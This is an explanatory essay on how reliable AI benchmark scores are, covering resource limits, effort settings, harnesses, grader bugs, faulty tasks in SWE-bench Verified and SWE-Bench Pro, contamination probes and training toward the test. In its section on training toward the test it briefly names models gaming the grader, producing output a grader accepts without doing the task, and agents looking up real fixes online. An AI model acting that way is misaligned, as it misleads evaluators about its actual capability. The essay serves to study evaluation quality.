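The method works less well for models better than all those used to estimate difficulty. Questions that no earlier model could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the program can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly. Two models may also answer different questions, so their results can't simply be compared task by task.

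### Computing resources

Better questions and more runs don't reduce setup error. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* that its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. In this benchmark, a model completes tasks on a computer through typed commands, and each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded that amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

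Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, a larger gap than the one between many neighbouring models at the top of a leaderboard. Using 50,000 tasks instead of 500 would reduce the standard error of an 80% score to about 0.2 points, but it would not remove a 6-point effect of this kind.

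Up to about three times the recommended amounts, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points while failures fell by only 1.6, because the model could use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models started by installing a large set of standard software packages and ran out of memory under tight limits. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and didn't need the packages. The resource limit therefore changes what the benchmark measures, from writing efficient programs when resources are tight to using resources well when they are plentiful.

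The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the models ran under documented, matching conditions. That is a sensible rule of thumb for coding agents, but it comes mostly from one company's tests of its own models, and other benchmarks may need a different margin.

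Infrastructure can also change which tasks are scored. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of technical problems. A model that passed 382 of those 477 tasks would have a reported score of 80.1%, but its score on all 500 could be anything from 76.4% to 81%.

### Effort settings and harnesses

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Changing this setting can move a score more than a new release does. On an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra scores 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum. Someone who compared an old model at low effort with a new one at maximum would mistake the effect of the setting for progress.

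More effort doesn't always raise the score. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical systems, going from low to high effort raised one model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%, on the same 200 questions. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT‑6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Some other models' scores fell by less than 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

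Random error can easily be mistaken for an effect of effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that raising the effort of GPT‑5.6 Sol from high to extra-high reduced its score on Terminal-Bench from 76 to 73 of 89 tasks. It solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. By the paired formula, that drop of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is not evidence that the extra effort did harm. Scores on a hard task can also vary widely between runs. On *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to analyse particle physics data, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 8% and 89% of an expert's score in three runs at the default effort. Its average scores at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but three runs at each level are too few to rank them.

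Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same as rerunning, while switching model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. In one case, two harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run but 3.4 points apart in the second, a gap that would have looked statistically significant from that run alone.

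Other experiments found very large setup effects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model at maximum effort scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it writes, and 98.6% in a second harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Switching to low effort reduced the score to 17.5% in the standard harness but only to 98.0% in the second. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar effect in coding when a model could see only a small amount of text at once. A harness that shortened old tool results as that space filled up, and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled, raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 of 169.

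A harness probably matters most when it leaves a model without something it needs, such as memory of its earlier work. Liu and Han's largest exceptions partly fit this explanation. One harness, OpenCode, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue after a reply reached the length limit. But with another model, OpenCode beat another harness by 14 points on the hardest tasks, so one model's results in a harness are a poor guide to another's.

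ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same simple interface, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. A customer who will use those tools should care more about the second result.

### Errors in the grading software

The software that runs a benchmark can also fail without anyone noticing. Liu, one of the two researchers behind the harness comparison, checked two public leaderboards using only their published records. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which includes a test where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL had run nine models in both a harness built for this kind of test and a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that involved the booking database, scores were 13 points lower with the general-purpose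 harness, which suggested that making a harness general greatly reduces performance.

Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the gap came from the grader. The grader ran only if the agent handed the customer over to a human or the customer sent a stop signal. The general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit, and no stop signal followed. The grader scored 98% of the specialised harness's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose one's, and the software recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the conversations by the same rule, the general-purpose harness rose from 30% to 43% and tied with the specialised one.

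Most of that gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, which the benchmark counts as passed if the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that did require a change, the score rose less, from 28% to 33%. The correction therefore shows that the published comparison was unfair, but not that the general-purpose harness had actually solved all the tasks it gained.

Liu found other errors of the same kind. HAL counted some model calls twice, so it reported exactly double the real cost for 70 of 134 runs ($149.98 instead of $74.99 in one case). On the other leaderboard, for τ²-bench, a program for re-grading old results failed to recognise the type of agent in four files and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed them as results. Even a correct change to the grader can affect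 a ranking. An announced fix to τ²-bench's banking test moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth, so scores from before and after the fix aren't directly comparable.

More runs would not have exposed any of these errors, because the software would have repeated them each time. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of attempts that the grader scored and the grader version used for each result. Readers would have seen the problem immediately if the score had been listed as "30%, with 51% graded". HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added notes, but did not change the original numbers. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so nobody knows how common such errors are. None of the errors he found changes which generation of models is stronger, so the leaderboards can still show the direction of progress, even where they can't be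 used to choose between two harnesses.

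## Checking for faulty tasks

If a task is faulty, its grader can work exactly as intended and still give the wrong result every time. The effect on a comparison between models depends on how many tasks are faulty and how well each model does on them.

### What faulty tasks do to a score

Let *e* be the share of tasks that are faulty, *p* a model's pass rate on the sound tasks and *g* its pass rate on the faulty ones. Its score is

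*s* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eg*.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimate that 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that require something the description doesn't specify. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of those tasks and 88% of the others. With these realistic values, the formula gives 0.77 × 0.88 + 0.23 × 0.31, or a score of about 75%, for systems that solve 88% of the unflagged tasks.

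If models A and B have the same pass rate on the faulty tasks, the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ = (1 − *e*)(*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ).

The gap shrinks but the order stays the same, as it did for the three invented models. A true gap of 4 points becomes 3.4 points when 16% of tasks are faulty and 2.8 points when 30% are. The smaller gap doesn't weaken the evidence if both models fail every faulty task, because those tasks add no disagreements and the task-by-task comparison comes out the same without them. But faulty tasks that models pass or fail by luck add noise.

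The order flips only if the weaker model, B, is better at the faulty tasks by enough to make up for its deficit on the sound ones:

*g*ʙ − *g*ᴀ > (*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ)(1 − *e*)/*e*.

With a true gap of 4 points, B needs a lead of more than 21 points on the faulty tasks to score higher overall if they make up 16% of the benchmark, but about 9 points if they make up 30%. With a true gap of 1 point and 30% faulty tasks, a lead of 2.3 points is enough. Faulty tasks are therefore fairly unlikely to reverse a large gap, but the order of models with nearly equal scores may depend on which one happens to write code like the maintainers' or was trained on it.

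The formula also applies to the pace of progress. If newer models improve more on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones, for reasons unrelated to skill, the score will rise faster than capability does.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

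They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty. In 49 of these, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way. One such task was to make a diagram tool, part of the Python program pylint, read type hints (notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds). The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the maintainers of SymPy had fixed three separate problems with one function in a single change. The task described only one of the problems, but its tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

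At least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty, since the audit found faults in 82 of its 500 tasks. The 59.4% rate among audited tasks can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the audit sampled frequently failed tasks, and tests that reject correct answers cause failures. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have overly strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy. Others may have tests so weak that a wrong answer passes, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

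Aggarwal and Hu's higher estimate covers all 500 tasks but counts only those with overly strict tests. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6.1 Sol, read each description and its tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task was flagged as too strict only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If the true share of overly strict tasks is *e*, the method should flag 0.89*e* + 0.04(1 − *e*) of the benchmark. It flagged 23.4%, which makes *e* about 23%, so the missed tasks and false flags almost cancel out. But the known cases were clear ones, and the method may do worse on borderline tasks.

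If models failed all 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then be solving about 97% of the other tasks, and progress would have slowed mostly because few solvable tasks were left. The real ceiling was higher, because GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. It stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

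### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, many of which require changes to several files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best models at the time solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI called the benchmark "not perfect", referring to contamination. It had not yet audited the tasks for faults.

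OpenAI audited the benchmark after the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of those tasks, AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the results as about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a faulty task that told the model to use a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

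These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They could still be too low, because the reviewers did not look at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI named no replacement and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. Artificial Analysis had already switched from SWE-Bench Pro to Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE in June, but for a different reason: some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

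### Why scores exceeded the apparent ceiling

If 30% of the tasks are broken and models fail all of them, no model can score above 70%. Yet the best had reached 80.3%. Even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass a good many broken ones:

| Estimate of broken tasks | Highest score if models fail them all | Share of broken tasks a model must pass to score 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
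| 27.4% (agents and a researcher) | 72.6% | at least 28% |
| About 30% (OpenAI's summary) | 70.0% | at least 34% |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 65.9% | at least 42% |

Under the 30% estimate, a model that solved only 90% of the sound tasks would have had to pass about 58% of the broken ones. A list of the broken tasks would let anyone count how many the top models passed. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI has not published its labels for either audit, so the explanation has to come from indirect evidence.

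Some of the excess comes from weak tests, which raise scores. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents gave this as the problem for 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers for 9.4%. If a model passed every such task, those passes would account for 4.1 of the 7.7 points above the ceiling on the agents' count, or 9.4 of the 14.4 points on the engineers'. Weak tests can explain between half and two-thirds of the minimum excess, and a smaller share of the actual excess if the model also failed some sound tasks.

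Hidden requirements are unfair, but models can sometimes guess them because the surrounding code may suggest the expected name or error message. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of models flagged four tasks that nearly every leading system had solved. The tests for those tasks required details such as an exact error message or a fixed list order, and the systems' choices had mostly matched. The 31% average on flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified is close to the 34% that the 30% estimate requires, although models may have passed some of those tasks from memory.

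Contamination is harder to separate from guessing, since a remembered fix and a good guess both pass the test. Agents with internet access could also look up the real fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one model no longer passed many tasks once they blocked its access to GitHub. Contamination probably raised pass rates on sound tasks too, not just broken ones.

The remaining possibility is that the auditors were wrong. The true share of broken tasks would have to be below 20% to explain the excess without any passes on broken tasks, which would mean about a third of the tasks OpenAI called broken were sound. That seems too many, because "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 flagged tasks. However, the engineers could see the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, and it may have influenced them.

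Other audits of the same 731 tasks give very different totals, mainly because they count different things. One is *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI agent to inspect 168 benchmarks.

| Audit | What it counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Major problems only | 85 | 11.6% |
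| Wang and colleagues | Major or minor problems | 227 | 31.1% |
| OpenAI | Broken tasks | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests stricter than the description | 258 | 35.3% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 | 65.7% |

Wang and colleagues call a problem major if expertise can't make up for what the prompt leaves out, or if the tests don't match the task. A problem is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require, though some would choose a reasonable alternative and fail. Their count of major problems is far below OpenAI's count, but adding the minor ones makes the two almost equal. This supports the idea that a good model can sometimes pass many of the "broken" tasks. The 480 tasks in the last row include 223 whose only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the software running irrelevant tests, so 480 overstates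 how many tasks had been giving wrong grades.

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, also tested the ceiling more directly. They removed 89 tasks, repaired 391 and ran current models on the remaining 642. The best system solved 99.4%, and each task was solved by at least one system. In one repaired task, an agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name can't be read, the test requires "Sample" rather than "Sample.app", a rule missing from the original instructions. None of the systems tested on the original version solved the task. After the engineers added the rule, all five tested systems solved it.

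This is good evidence that faulty tasks, rather than difficult ones, caused most of the strongest models' failures. It is weaker evidence about the model that scored 80.3%, because the systems tested in October were newer and the repaired instructions gave them more help. If that earlier model had also solved 99% of the sound tasks, its pass rate on the broken ones would be about 37% by the formula. Weak tests and good guesses could plausibly produce that rate with little memorization. OpenAI calls a task broken when its grade can't be trusted, even if a model can pass it, so one minus the share of broken tasks is a poor estimate of a benchmark's highest achievable score.

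### What happens to rankings after correction

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known early study of this question, examined ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program picked out items for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and five online workers judged each item that the researchers sent for checking. About half of the labels they checked were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten collections, and about 6% in ImageNet.

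Correcting ImageNet's labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models overall, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet‑18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

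The formula shows why both results can be true. Those images made up only 2.9% of the test, too few for even a large reversal on them to affect the total. If they had made up about 9%, ResNet‑18 would have beaten the larger ResNet‑50 on the corrected labels, while the original labels would still have favoured ResNet‑50. Estimates of the share of faulty tasks in coding benchmarks are well above 9%, so the ImageNet finding that errors had little effect on the overall result may not hold for them.

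More recently, Wang and colleagues used an auditor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, to read the instructions, tests and setup of 34,285 tasks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety benchmarks, where graders often have to judge open-ended answers. When people checked 56 of the major problems, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%, so false alarms probably inflate the overall figure somewhat. The auditor also misses faults. A version that could read records of agents' attempts found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had identified independently.

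Wang and colleagues used that second version to recalculate the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the flagged tasks. Dropping the tasks with major problems raised the leading scores by about 5 points, and most systems moved by no more than two places. Dropping those with minor problems as well raised the leading scores by 11 to 13 points. The top three kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. Only 2 points had separated those two, so even these changes were mostly among systems with similar scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the leader stayed first and other systems moved by up to seven places.

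Wang and colleagues checked whether the auditor merely flags whatever agents fail, since removing those tasks would raise scores even if nothing was wrong with them. On most benchmarks, the agent had passed a good number of the flagged tasks, so the auditor was not flagging only failures. It may still be more likely to flag hard tasks than easy ones.

Regrading old attempts avoids some of this difficulty, because the tasks stay in the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 attempts that had failed them, and 61% passed. Each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. That is a difference of up to 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, so the strict tests had not lowered all their scores equally. Of the 30 systems, 28 would change rank, by up to ten places. But these numbers are upper limits, because a looser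 test also accepts some wrong fixes. When the same model loosened tests that nobody had flagged, 29% of failed attempts passed, and several of those the researchers inspected were incomplete.

Correcting tests that are too lenient lowers the scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong fixes that the original tests had missed. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the attempts that had passed. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the leading system dropped to fifth place. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, since a new test can also require something the task didn't specify.

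Correcting the overly strict tests therefore raises scores by up to 12 points, while correcting the weak ones lowers the top score by almost 17. Someone who checked for only one of these faults would conclude that SWE-bench Verified understates or overstates what models can do, depending on the fault, so claims about the level of capability need both checks. Claims about how systems rank are more reliable, although nearly every correction changes the exact order of systems with similar scores.

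### Choosing which tasks to audit

The simplest way to estimate the share of faulty tasks is to review a random sample of the whole benchmark, including tasks that models pass. If reviewers find 30 faulty tasks in a sample of 100, the true share probably lies between 21% and 39%. This estimate is imprecise, but it applies to the whole benchmark, unlike an estimate based only on tasks that models fail.

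An evaluator who has already audited the tasks that models failed can keep those results and review a random sample of the remaining tasks. Suppose that, after OpenAI's first audit, engineers had also reviewed 60 of the 362 remaining tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found six of them faulty. This would suggest about 36 faulty tasks among the 362. With the 82 already found, the total would be 118, or 23.6% of the benchmark, with a plausible range of roughly 18% to 29%.

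Northcutt and colleagues did something similar with ImageNet. Besides the images their program had flagged, experts reviewed one random unflagged image from each of the 1,000 categories, and judged 16% of these unflagged images' labels wrong. The program had left 89% of all images unflagged, so these errors added about 14 percentage points to the estimated error rate, raising it from 6% to about 20%. Unflagged images were less likely to be mislabelled than flagged ones, but they contained most of the errors because there were so many more of them.

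For each sampled task, reviewers should read both attempts the grader accepted, which can reveal tests that are too weak, and attempts it rejected, which can reveal tests that are too strict. Datacurve checked both kinds, using a language model to judge attempts by ten model configurations on 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 76%, though 30 tasks are too few to be confident of that number.

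Datacurve put the corresponding rates for DeepSWE at 1.1% and 0.3%, but it was comparing its own product with a rival. *TestJack* (2026) later found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had underspecified prompts. The two findings are compatible because an underspecified prompt doesn't always lead to a wrong grade. In one task that *TestJack* describes, the prompt allows two readings, but the official tests check only a case in which both give the same result. Reviewers should therefore record whether each flaw they find changes the grade of a reasonable answer.

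Failed attempts are still worth studying because they expose faults that are hard to notice by reading alone. Dan and colleagues had an AI agent compare every task's instructions with its tests, and it flagged 161 tasks. A separate review of failed attempts flagged 54, including 39 that the comparison had missed. Some faults became visible only when a capable model wrote a sensible solution and the tests rejected it. Such a search is a good way to find tasks to repair, but estimating how common the faults are requires the random sample.

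Cost is no longer a strong reason to inspect only failures. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five language models to audit 50 complex biology tasks for under $15. With the same method, they found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks that had already been through several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One task required a list of drugs written as chemical formulas, but the grader searched for the drugs' names. People still need to check what these tools report. Tu and colleagues also warn that their tool's agreement with a list of known faults doesn't measure its accuracy, because the list may be incomplete and a reported fault that isn't on it may be real.

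An evaluator can test reviewers by mixing in tasks already known to be sound and counting how often reviewers call them faulty, as Aggarwal and Hu did with their pair of models. It also helps to hide which models passed a task until reviewers have given a verdict. Dan and colleagues checked repaired tasks more strictly. They required a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the real fix, to solve the task from the new instructions alone.

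Finally, the auditor should publish a verdict for every task reviewed. Ganhotra argues that leaderboards should come with such records and with a second score for any cleaner subset. Anyone can then calculate each model's pass rates on sound and faulty tasks separately, and see whether the model in second place is there only because of the faulty ones.

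## Checking for training toward the test

A comparison can still mislead if only one developer built its model with the benchmark in mind, even when the graders are sound and the lead is well beyond the noise. Developers can target a benchmark through cheating or ordinary engineering, and different methods distort scores differently.

A model may have *memorised answers* from a contaminated benchmark. It may have had *task training*, meaning practice on the same kind of task, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions that don't appear in the test. Its developer may have used *selection*, testing many versions and releasing the one with the highest score. Or the model may be *gaming the grader*, producing something the grader accepts without actually doing the task.

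| | Ordering | Level | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Wrong if some models have seen much more of the test than others | Too high for new tasks | Too fast if newer models have seen more of the test |
| Task training | Right for this kind of task, possibly wrong for broader ability | Right for this kind of task, too high for others | Too fast while the practice is spreading |
| Selection | Mostly right if developers search about equally hard | Slightly too high | Mostly right unless developers test ever more versions |
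| Gaming the grader | Wrong if some models do it more often than others | Too high | Can jump with no gain in capability |

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on training agents, describes a thorough search for overlap with benchmarks. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A search for identical text alone misses paraphrased test questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. The search covered only those 1,535 tasks, not everything else a model might have read. Only someone who holds the training data can make such a search, so outsiders have to question the finished model instead.

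### Probing models for memorised solutions

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own model, GPT‑5.2. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT‑5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without training on the benchmark, but the knowledge would help it pass the tests either way.

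OpenAI then used GPT‑5 to question GPT‑5.2‑Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT‑5 had the task's identifier, its description, the maintainers' fix and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed, from "none" to "strong". When a reply was rated strong, a second judge checked that GPT‑5 had not itself revealed too much. People reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

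All three models reproduced a fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini produced the maintainers' new rule for valid usernames. GPT‑5.2 reproduced another fix after a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The hint gave away half of the answer, but GPT‑5.2 also included the maintainers' check for a missing password, which wasn't in the hint.

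The published example from Claude is weaker evidence. Claude named the right file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the maintainers had deleted. Those lines had been in the project's public code before the fix, so Claude could have memorised them without seeing the fix.

Even a perfect probe would show only that a model had seen a solution, not how much that raised its score. Suppose a model has seen the solutions to 100 of the 500 tasks. If it could have solved 90 of those anyway, memory adds at most 10 tasks, or 2 points. If it could have solved only 40, memory could add up to 12 points. The probe would give the same result in both cases. A model may also recall a fix after 15 turns of tailored questions but never use it in an ordinary attempt, and a model that recalls nothing may still have learned from the solution.

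OpenAI's evidence that models do better on problems they have seen comes closer to measuring how much exposure raises scores, but well-known problems may be both easier to solve and more common in training data. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement therefore goes further than the probe can support. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of exposure in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This helps compare how exposed the two benchmarks were, but measuring how much exposure raises scores requires similar tasks that the models can't have seen.

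### Testing on fresh questions

The classic example of this method is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, the site that had supplied the originals, choosing ones uploaded during a similar period. They hired online workers to check the labels using the original instructions, which produced 10,000 new test images. They then ran old and new models on both the original test set and the new one.

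A model's fall in accuracy is the sum of three parts:

old score − new score = (gain from adapting to the old test) + (extra difficulty of the new test) + (luck in drawing the new images).

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and luck could explain only about one point in either direction. Nobody can tell from a single model whether the drop came from adaptation to the test or from a difference in difficulty, but comparing many models makes this possible. Researchers had spent years tuning successive models on the same images, so if adaptation were the cause, accuracy should have fallen most for the later models.

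They did not. AlexNet, the model that made neural networks famous in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. PNASNet, the best model on the old images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, the results lay close to the line

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2,

so a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one on the new test. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. They concluded that the new test was slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely explanation. PNASNet dropped from first place to third and AlexNet stayed 64th.

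The old test kept the models in the same order as the new one and did not exaggerate the later gains, which is reassuring evidence about the pace of progress. It was a much worse guide to the level of accuracy. By one measure, the best model's drop on the new test was equivalent to about five years of progress.

An evaluator can estimate how much memorisation raised a language model's score by writing new tasks with the benchmark's original procedure, after the models' training has ended, and running every model on both sets. Suppose three models score 70% on the old tasks. Two of them score 64% on the new tasks, and the third scores 52%. The 6-point drop shared by all three probably means the new tasks are harder. The third model's further 12-point drop is a reasonable estimate of how much it gained from having seen the old test, provided there are enough new tasks to rule out luck.

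However, testing a model on fresh questions does not detect practice on the same kind of task. Such practice helps with new questions as much as with old ones, so a model heavily trained on the task can easily pass.

### Why rankings can survive a reused test

The standard advice is to use a test set only once, because each look at the results lets the developer adjust the model to the test. Image researchers reused test sets for almost a decade, and their rankings of models still held up. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

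Rankings can survive partly because a large test set limits how much a team can gain by publishing only its best score. Suppose a team trains 100 equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. On average, that score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. ImageNet's original set has 50,000 images, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is about 0.18 points and the published score would be too high by less than half a point. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, the same selection would add about 4.5 points. Both figures are upper estimates, because versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks.

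The bonus also grows slowly with the number of versions tried. The best score among 10 versions lies about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, and the best among 1,000 about 3.2. If one company tries 10 versions and its rival tries 1,000, the rival gains roughly 3 extra points on a 500-task test. That could reverse their ranking only if the two were close. If both companies try similar numbers of versions, the bonus mostly cancels out of the comparison. The same is true when comparing two generations of models from one company.

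This argument applies only when a developer uses test scores to choose among finished versions of a model. A developer who used repeated scores to work out the answers to particular questions could gain far more. The argument also assumes that the models being compared had similar training. ImageNet models largely met this condition because they were trained on the same photographs, but language models do not meet it.

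### When some models have practised and others have not

*Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that unequal preparation distorts comparisons. It studied 56 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, on two benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for grade-school mathematics. It divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers had begun to mix question-and-answer material into the first stage of training. Some also chose their training data by checking which mixture gave better benchmark scores, which combines selection with task training.

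Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers needed to compare models that had used the same amount. They fitted the formula

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *A* is a model's accuracy, *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is the point at which more of it starts to help. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the advantage of being new at equal computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

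They corrected for this by giving every model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than chance gained more than ten points. After this training, *θ* was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

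Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether the correction might erase real differences between models along with artificial ones. They gave the practice to copies of older models, and the copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. When both groups then received the full training, the lead disappeared. The correction had removed an advantage that the researchers knew came from practice, because they had created it. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the correction, so it had not simply raised every model to the same maximum score.

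Another experiment suggests that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions and had not simply memorised MMLU. This is a real skill, but it is not the general knowledge that MMLU is supposed to measure. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally test whether a model assigns a high probability to the right answer as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no apparent advantage in that form, but they did when the researchers rewrote the items as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU.

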